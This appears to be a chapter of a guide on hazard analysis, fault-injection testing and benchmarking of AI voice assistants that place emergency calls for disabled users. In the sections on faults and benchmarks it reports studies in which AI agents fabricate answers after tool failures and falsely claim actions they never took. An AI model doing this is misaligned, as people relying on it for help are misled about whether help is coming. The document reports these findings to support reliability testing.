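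A careful FMEA team could have added rows for both problems. STPA makes them harder to overlook because the analyst has to consider stopping too soon and going on too long for every continuing action. Leveson and Thomas, leading advocates of STPA, write that it found everything the older methods found in every comparison, plus much more, at lower cost. They refer readers to STPA workshops for some of the evidence. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and treats its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. STPA also deliberately considers the worst case, so a team with a limited budget still needs a way to decide what to fix first.

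SAE International published a standard for the method, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*, in March 2025. The standard specifies what an analysis must contain, and a companion document explains how to carry one out.

### STPA on AI assistants

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that the step of finding unsafe actions needs minimal modification to work on AI systems. One of its examples is an artificial pancreas that releases too little insulin.

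*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a hypothetical LLM-based calendar assistant. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the assistant moves a meeting that clashes with it. The assistant then emails the colleagues involved and mentions the appointment, even though the calendar and the email program both work properly.

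Doshi and colleagues turn hazards like this into rules of four kinds, and separate software enforces the rules so that the language model can't skip them. The same four kinds fit the call for help:

- **Required:** if no person answers a call, the assistant must try someone else.
- **Blocked:** the assistant can't close the request until a person has agreed to help or the woman has cancelled.
- **Allowed:** the assistant can call her chosen contacts without asking her.
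- **Needs confirmation:** the assistant has to check with her before it sends an unclear request to an emergency call centre.

Most actions should be in the first three groups, because people who get too many confirmation requests stop paying attention to them. Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a mathematical model of the calendar assistant. A program searched the possible sequences of actions, up to a fixed length, and found leaks only when the rules were absent. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real assistant.

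Teams can also have a language model do the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and finds hazards such as the tool emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors. A manufacturer that generates its failure table this way should have people check it, preferably including some who depend on a speaker.

### Two routes that fail together

Suppose the speaker's two routes, the home internet and the mobile network, each fail 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.01% of calls, or 100 in a million.

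Now suppose that a tenth of each route's failures come from a cause they share, such as a crash of the speaker's software. The shared cause stops both routes 0.1% of the time. Each route also fails separately 0.9% of the time, and those separate failures coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0081% of the time. Both routes therefore fail on about 0.11% of calls, or 1,081 in a million, which is almost eleven times as many as before.

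Nearly all of the lost calls now come from the shared cause, so that is where improvements pay off:

| Change to the speaker | Calls lost per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1,081 |
| Halve the separate failures of both routes | 1,020 |
| Add a third route with the same shared cause | 1,001 |
| Halve the shared failures | 581 |

The effect of shared errors is easy to miscalculate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes having several AI agents vote on each answer and gives a formula for errors they share. The formula also gives about 0.11% for the two phone routes. But the paper concludes that 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could have errors with a correlation of 0.99 and still fail only 3.4 times in a million. Its own formula gives a failure rate of almost 5%, barely lower than a single agent's.

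Failures can be strongly correlated between language models. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of tasks, whereas independent failures would have produced 14.6%. Those figures imply that when one agent failed, the other also failed at least nine times in ten. Using models from different companies weakened the correlation but didn't remove it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models it examined failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors. A second language model is therefore a weak check on whether the first one understood the woman, especially if both come from the same developer.

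A truly separate fallback can help a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between AI agents. Groups with an alternative path for the information completed 53% of their tasks, while groups that passed it along a chain or through a hierarchy completed about 3%.

Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying reliabilities unless there is evidence of independence. A manufacturer can look for that evidence by listing everything the two routes share. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes a similar practice in data centres, where operators keep copies of data on separate power supplies and in separate zones. The speaker's routes share its battery, microphone, speech recognition and contact list, as well as Anna's phone. If that phone is switched off, both routes lead to voicemail. The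 Optus outage also showed that a working fallback can fail to take over.

Adding a second contact removes the dependence on Anna's phone, but two people can still miss a call for the same reason, such as being asleep. Suppose Anna and Tom each miss 10% of calls during the day and 60% during the eight hours when they are both asleep. Each then misses about 27% of calls overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same call 7% of the time. Because they sleep at the same time, the figure is nearly 13% overall and 36% at night. The third contact should therefore be somewhere with staff awake all night.

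### An ordered response plan

The plan below combines the table's responses with the rules from STPA. Each step begins no later than the time shown, counted from the end of her request.

| Latest start | Response | What the assistant does | What it tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Confirm, only if the request is unclear | Asks one question and counts 10 seconds of silence as yes | "Do you need help?" |
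| 15 seconds | Carry out the request | Calls Anna | "Calling Anna." |
| 25 seconds | Retry | Starts a second call over the mobile connection if Anna's phone isn't ringing | "The first connection didn't work, so I'm trying another." |
| 60 seconds | Alert | Leaves Anna a voicemail and sends a text to her and Tom | "Anna hasn't answered. I've left her a message." |
| 60 seconds | Escalate | Calls Tom while the messages go out | "I'm calling Tom now." |
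| 95 seconds | Escalate | Calls the monitoring centre | "Tom hasn't answered either. I'm calling the monitoring centre." |
| 2 minutes 5 seconds | Escalate, if the request was clear | Calls the emergency call centre, if the speaker can | "I haven't reached anyone yet, so I'm calling 911." |
| After that | Retry | Sounds the siren between calls and goes through the list again, with a gap after each round | "I'm still trying. You can say 'cancel the call' to stop." |

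If the request is clear and each phone starts ringing within five seconds, the call to the monitoring centre begins after about one minute.

"I've fallen" is clear enough for the assistant to skip the first step, because failing to call Anna would do much more harm than calling her needlessly. Under the plan, the assistant asks for confirmation only if it has recognized neither "fallen" nor "help", and it asks only once. Pan and colleagues list unlimited retries and late escalation among the typical failures of AI agents, and the time limits should prevent both.

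The assistant could instead call Anna, Tom and the monitoring centre all at once. This would save up to 80 seconds, but it would wake Tom unnecessarily whenever Anna answers, and each of them might assume that someone else is going. A delay of that length rarely matters after a simple fall, but it matters a great deal if the woman can't breathe or is bleeding heavily. If she says either, the assistant should call 911 immediately, or the monitoring centre if it can't call 911.

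Unclear requests go no further than the monitoring centre unless she confirms aloud that she needs help, so a muffled television in an empty room might wake Anna and Tom but wouldn't trigger a 911 call.

When Anna picks up and presses 1, the assistant tells her mother "Anna is on the line" and connects them. It shouldn't close the request when they hang up, because Anna's car may not start. It can ask Anna how long she will take, and when that time has passed, ask her mother, "Has Anna arrived?" If her mother says no or doesn't answer, it starts again from the call to Anna.

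## Testing how an assistant behaves when something fails

The failure-mode analysis lists what a speaker should do when each part of a call for help breaks. To find out whether a real speaker does it, testers have to break those parts. They use fault injection, which means deliberately causing one fault at a time and recording how the system responds. Engineers have long done this to computers, and some companies do it to live services to find weaknesses before their customers do, as Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

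### A test script

In the script below, a recorded voice in the bathroom says "Call my daughter, I've fallen." Testers playing Anna and Tom answer after ten seconds of ringing and press 1. Times run from the end of the request, except in the last row. They allow a few seconds more than the response plan needs.

| Part broken | How the tester breaks it | What she must hear | A person on the line within |
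|---|---|---|---|
| None | | "Calling Anna" within 2 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Home internet | Unplug the line but leave the Wi-Fi on | Within 5 seconds, that the internet is down and the speaker is calling another way | 30 seconds |
| Power | Switch off the mains, including the router | The same | 30 seconds |
| Calling service | Accept the request but never ring Anna | Within 15 seconds, that the first connection didn't work | 40 seconds |
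| Anna's phone | Switch it off | Within 60 seconds, that Anna hasn't answered | 80 seconds (Tom) |
| Model response | Replace it with "Message sent" and place no call | "Calling Anna" within 10 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Microphone | Disconnect it | Within a minute of the fault, that the speaker can't hear | 10 minutes, when Anna confirms an alert |

The speaker fails a run if it misses either limit or says anything untrue. A false "Help is coming" after two seconds is worse than a true answer after ten, because the woman may stop trying to get help.

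Testers should confirm that each fault took effect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, set up 2,100 runs with faults, but in 118 of them the AI agent never used the broken part. Counting runs like these as passes makes a product look more robust than it is.

When Kraishan ran the same task twice with the same model and no fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. One failed call with the router unplugged therefore doesn't show that unplugging it caused the failure. Testers need to repeat both the first row and the router row and compare the results.

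The next step after testing single faults is to test pairs. The six parts make 15 pairs, and some faults are quite likely to occur together, such as a power cut at night while Anna's phone is off.

### Faults that look like success

Some faults produce an obvious error, such as an unplugged router, while others produce a plausible wrong result, such as a service that reports "answered" when voicemail picks up. Kraishan tested six models on both kinds of fault in 24 text-based tasks. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values.

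Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents a working set of files, databases and web services, introduced nine kinds of fault, and looked at what the agents then told the user. When the system refused access, 15.3% of runs ended with a made-up answer. When it returned only part of the data, the figure was 38.3%. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. DeepSeek-V4 made up answers least often, in 5.5% of runs overall, but did so in 27.2% of the runs with partial data.

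Telling the model to be careful doesn't seem to be enough. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result, but this didn't change how often the agent noticed a fault. Kaynar and colleagues had more success using a second, stronger model to supervise the first, along with ordinary code that compared the final answer with what the tools had returned. Made-up answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. A speaker could use the same kind of check, with separate software looking for the keypress in the call record before the speaker says "Anna is on the line".

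The results conflict on whether reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents made up more answers when prevented from reasoning step by step, while Kraishan found that reasoning models detected fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts. A manufacturer should test its own model instead of assuming that a more capable one will detect the fault.

Kaynar and colleagues also found that two AI judges agreed on only 67% of runs when sorting them by type of behaviour, such as "retry loop" or "drift", but on 94% when comparing the final answer with the known truth. Pass criteria should therefore be checkable from timings and call records.

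### Asking assistants for medical help

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 people medical problems to solve with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Participants asked in their own words, tried as often as they liked, and then said what they would do. An internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm those actions could cause.

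People completed only 168 of 394 tasks (43%). In 49 of those 168, the action they chose could have caused harm, and in 27 it could have killed someone. In four of those 49 cases, the person asked a complete question, the assistant failed, and the person retried with fewer details and acted on the answer. People naturally simplify a request when they retry, but they can leave out an allergy or medicine that changes which action is safe.

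In *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues (2023) asked each of four assistants eight questions about resuscitation. Nine of the 32 responses suggested calling the emergency services. Eleven gave instructions, but only four of those gave them aloud. The other seven showed them on a screen, which is little use to a blind person trying to resuscitate someone.

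Early chatbots could draw on more information but still miss obvious questions. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test in which Bing's chatbot coached a bystander who wasn't sure whether the victim was breathing. In five of ten runs, the chatbot didn't ask for the address.

Those assistants are now outdated. The best recent result on resuscitation is from UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*. In simulated emergencies, six general-purpose models covered an average of 90% of the basic steps and 70% of the advanced ones. The researchers then built ChatCPR, a coach based on dispatchers' training materials, and compared it with dispatchers on recordings of 12 real 911 calls. ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic steps and 99% of the advanced ones, while the dispatchers covered 85% and 63%.

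This is strong evidence that a model can give complete instructions, but weaker evidence that more people would survive. Nobody was doing chest compressions while ChatCPR gave instructions, whereas the dispatchers were handling frightened callers in real time.

### Why the same model passes one test and fails another

Recognizing an emergency from a description has proved harder. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health assistant on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. It chose too low a level, an error doctors call under-triage, in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). It made no such error in a separate set of 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as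 stroke.

The 64 responses came from only four cases, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned one asthma attack, described with and without test results. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about that asthma attack than about emergencies in general.

The format of the test also mattered, though it didn't always bias the result in the same direction. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the reference versions of the same cases through six other models. The models under-triaged the four emergencies 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt and 50% of the time when they answered a patient's message in free text. But on an asthma case the researchers wrote themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered answer, and in all 25 when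 it could write freely.

Neither format suits a home speaker. Testers should let the assistant talk as it normally would and then check whether it called anyone.

Later models still differ a good deal. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk breathing problems in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both recognized all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one, but five cases are far too few to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

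All these tests give the model a clear description written by somebody else. In a study of 1,298 people, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users describe the problem themselves. Three models from 2024 named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the person's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. Newer models probably ask better questions, but a user who is on the floor in pain will also leave things out.

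### Benchmarks for spoken agents

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares systems on 278 customer service tasks, such as exchanging an order by phone. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents, lost audio and interruptions. The voice models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

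Three of the failures would be serious in a call for help. One agent told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" when it had done nothing. Google's agent failed to respond to nearly a third of what callers said. OpenAI's agent responded every time, but it also reacted to nearly every cough and "mm-hmm". A smart speaker that did this might cancel a call for help because its user groaned.

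*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) ran each of 213 scenarios several times on 12 systems. It measured the share of scenarios each system got right at least once and the share it got right every time. On accuracy, the median gap between the two was 44 percentage points. A company can honestly advertise the higher figure, even though someone with only one way to call for help depends on the system working every time.

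The benchmarks cover different parts of the problem:

| Benchmark | Noise and accents | Impaired speech | Broken tools or services |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice | Yes, plus lost audio | No, synthetic voices | No, tools respond instantly |
| EVA-Bench | Yes, plus poor connections | Not among its variations | No, tools respond predictably |
| Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | Partly, from real recordings | Hesitations and self-corrections only | No, excluded on purpose |
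| Kaynar and colleagues | No, text only | No | Yes, nine kinds |

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) leaves out network and service faults so that it measures only the model. This is sensible for comparing models, but a good score doesn't show how an assistant behaves when the router is unplugged. Impaired speech has its own tests, such as *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), which separates results by severity. Those tests measure recognition but don't check whether the user's request leads to a completed call.

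None of the four was designed to represent a user who can't switch to a screen. In τ-Voice and EVA-Bench the caller can only speak, but neither measures whether the agent sends the caller to an app. It would be easy to add this measure by counting any answer that requires a screen as a failure.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) comes closest to testing the conversation the woman needs. It tests whether an agent can answer questions about its progress during a task (such as "Are you still calling her?"), let the user withdraw a request, and resume an announcement after an interruption.

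A test should also reward an assistant for asking when it needs to. Ramaswamy and colleagues used an exam-style prompt to instruct the model not to ask clarifying questions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues allowed free text, 60% of the answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report, and a test that ends after one answer can't score what follows. For a speaker, testers could mix 100 complete calls for help with 100 that lack a name. The assistant should lose points for asking a question after a complete request, because that wastes time, and for guessing after an incomplete one, because it may call the wrong person.

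The assistant's confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

### What simulated users can show

Most of these benchmarks use a second AI model to play the user, so testers can run the same conversation a thousand times, with the router failing at a different moment each time. This makes simulated users useful for finding crashes, endless loops and false claims of success.

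Simulated users are much worse at predicting what people will do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, cooperated more and complained less when things went wrong. Ray and colleagues also describe their simulator as more patient than real callers. A patient simulator would have waited through the 40 to 60 seconds of silence in the Optus outage and recorded a successful call.

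Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate moved by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. They also found that simulated users were the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If simulators struggle with these large groups, testers should compare a simulated user with cerebral palsy against people who have the condition before trusting it.

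Averages can hide differences between simulated and real users. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with simulated patients, ten times for each of 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30, the simulated patients chose either the right level of care every time or the wrong one every time, whereas real people's choices varied far more.

Developers can check a simulator before relying on it. Bogavelli and colleagues used automated checks to find simulated callers who had strayed from their instructions, and had to rerun 12% of trials. But such checks miss some problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three sets of checks failed to detect a simulator that gave one agent more favourable feedback.

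### Trials with disabled participants

Finding out whether people with aphasia understand a prompt such as "Say yes, or knock twice" requires testing it with them. But no test should require anyone to fall or to lose their only way to call for help.

Testers can avoid some of the danger by testing the parts of an emergency separately. *Effect of a smartphone application on dispatcher-assisted CPR and AED response* describes simulated cardiac arrests in Bangkok, in which researchers tested emergency dispatchers with volunteers playing the callers, and tested lay responders on another day. To test a smart speaker, testers can record a participant's request while she sits in a chair, then play it from a loudspeaker on the bathroom floor. This tests how the device handles distance and echo without putting her on the floor, though her voice would probably sound different if she were hurt.

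A laboratory visit shows how a person copes on one day, while a trial at home can also catch bad days, a moved router, a new Wi-Fi password, or a contact who changes her number. Mahmood and colleagues recorded older adults for four weeks, which would be a reasonable minimum for a home trial. Three to six months would be better for people whose speech changes with illness.

Suppose a man with ALS joins such a trial and already relies on a speaker. The researchers should leave that speaker alone and install a second one with a different wake word. They inject faults only when somebody else is at home, so he knows the week and the hours but not the minute. If he says "This is real", the test ends at once, every connection comes back, and the speaker calls for help. The researchers need to test that phrase with his voice before anything else, and give him a switch that does the same thing in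 case the phrase fails.

Practical details affect who takes part. Sessions should be short, consent forms should work by voice or with a helper, and participants should get paid even if they stop early. Otherwise the people with the most severe impairments will drop out and the results will look better than they should. Bickmore and colleagues admitted only native English speakers because a pilot had shown very high error rates for non-native speakers. This kept the experiment manageable but excluded the people the assistants served worst.

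Researchers should also keep the sessions that go wrong by accident. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants in their experiment after a technical fault stopped some models from responding. That was reasonable in a study of medical advice, but those sessions would have been among the most useful in a study of failures.

Even a good trial will be somewhat optimistic, because a participant who knows that a researcher is nearby has less reason to panic.

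### Testing emergency calls

A speaker that can call 911 needs testing too, but 3,000 one-minute test calls would occupy an operator for 50 hours. Most tests should go to an imitation call centre, an ordinary phone number where a tester or a recording plays the operator. The tester or recording can also do things a real operator shouldn't be asked to do, such as hang up halfway through a call.

The next step is to check the address. On some internet phone services, dialling 933 reads back the registered emergency address. The University of Illinois' *Teams Phone E911 Location Test* recommends this for testing without dialling 911, and Telnyx's *How do I test E911 service* confirms that the call doesn't send emergency responders. A speaker could offer the same check by voice whenever it joins a new network. This would catch a wrong address, but it wouldn't show that a 911 call would reach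 the right centre.

Testers need a few real 911 calls, arranged beforehand, to check the route, the address and whether the operator can hear the caller. The Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency's *Making a Test Call to 911* warns people not to simply dial 911. The Tennessee Emergency Communications Board's *How to Test Your Telephone With 911* tells them to contact the local centre on its non-emergency line first. One or two calls for each type of connection, at a quiet hour, are enough.

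### Three thousand trials and ten speakers

Suppose a speaker passes 100 tests without a failure. If it fails with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of 100 passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time. For n trials, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/n

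This is the 95% upper bound, and statisticians call the formula the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For 5 and 10 trials, the table uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too high when n is small.) Showing that a speaker fails less than once in 1,000 calls takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. The chatbots that recognized all five emergencies in the test could still miss almost half of all emergencies.

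Fault injection greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose the home internet is down 1% of the time, and the speaker handles 30 injected internet failures correctly. The upper bound on the share of failures it mishandles is about 10%, so internet failures leave at most about 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% of calls unanswered. Without injection, it would take about 3,000 trials to establish the same bound for that fault. This method requires knowing how often the fault occurs, and it doesn't test for faults that nobody thought to inject.

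The rule also assumes that trials are independent, but trials from the same person aren't. Suppose one user in 20 has a voice the speaker never understands, and a company recruits ten people at random and records 300 calls from each. The chance that none of the ten has such a voice is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The company would then most likely see 3,000 successes out of 3,000, even though 5% of its customers could never call for help.

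Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If each person contributes m trials, and the results from one person have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ten people each run 300 trials, and the correlation between trials by the same person is just 0.1, the effective sample size is 97 and the upper bound is about 3%, not 0.1%. If 300 people each run ten trials, the total is still 3,000, but the effective size is about 1,580 and the bound is 0.19%. Trials that share a home, router or accent can also be correlated, so testers should spread their trials over as many of each as they can.

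Testers should also report results separately for each group of users, because an overall rate can hide a group that does badly. If 950 of 1,000 trials involve people with typical speech and have no failures, and the other 50 involve people with severe dysarthria and have ten, the overall failure rate is 1%, but the rate for people with dysarthria is 20%. Averages can also hide differences between agents. In τ-Voice, adding varied accents to clear audio cut the average success rate by 10 percentage points, but the drop was 1 point for Google's agent and 18 for xAI's.

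Few companies could recruit 3,000 people with severe dysarthria, but they can still publish the upper bound on the failure rate for the people they did test. If 50 people make one call each and no call fails, that bound is about 6%. A buyer with dysarthria can then decide whether that is low enough to rely on the assistant without a second way to call.

### After release

No test before release covers every home, so the manufacturer has to keep counting failures after release. For each request for help, a speaker can record the time of the request, each call it attempted, what it told the user, and when a person answered, without keeping the audio. The most useful number is the share of requests where nobody was reached, broken down by group where users have agreed to say which groups they belong to.

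The record is incomplete because a speaker logs nothing when it fails to wake. Manufacturers can cover part of this gap with regular drills. Once a month, the speaker prompts its user to make a test call from wherever she is most likely to fall, and if a drill is missed, somebody checks on the device. Manufacturers can also have smart speakers in their own buildings place a test call through each phone network every few minutes, to detect a failed calling service before a customer does.

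Drills also help reveal a faulty update sooner. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. At that rate, it takes about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 10,000 speakers have the update and each user calls for help once every two years, reaching 300 calls takes about three weeks. With monthly drills, it takes less than a day.

An assistant can change without any visible update, because much of its software runs on the company's servers. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that their results describe ChatGPT Health at one point in time and may change as OpenAI updates it. Similarly, a speaker that passed every row of the test script in March may not pass after an update. The company should rerun the whole script whenever it changes the language model, the speech recognizer or the calling service, using the same recordings and faults. *ToolMisuseBench*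 (2026) shows how to do this for simulated tools, with fault plans that testers can replay exactly. If the new version fails where the old one passed, the software change is the most likely reason, though testers still need repeated runs to rule out chance.

Companies often release an update to a small share of devices first. People who depend on a speaker to call for help shouldn't be in that first group unless they volunteer. They still need security fixes quickly, so the company could send those at once and hold back changes to how the speaker understands speech until a few thousand drills have gone well. It should also keep the previous version ready on its servers, because a woman who finds that "call my daughter" has stopped working can't wait for the next release.
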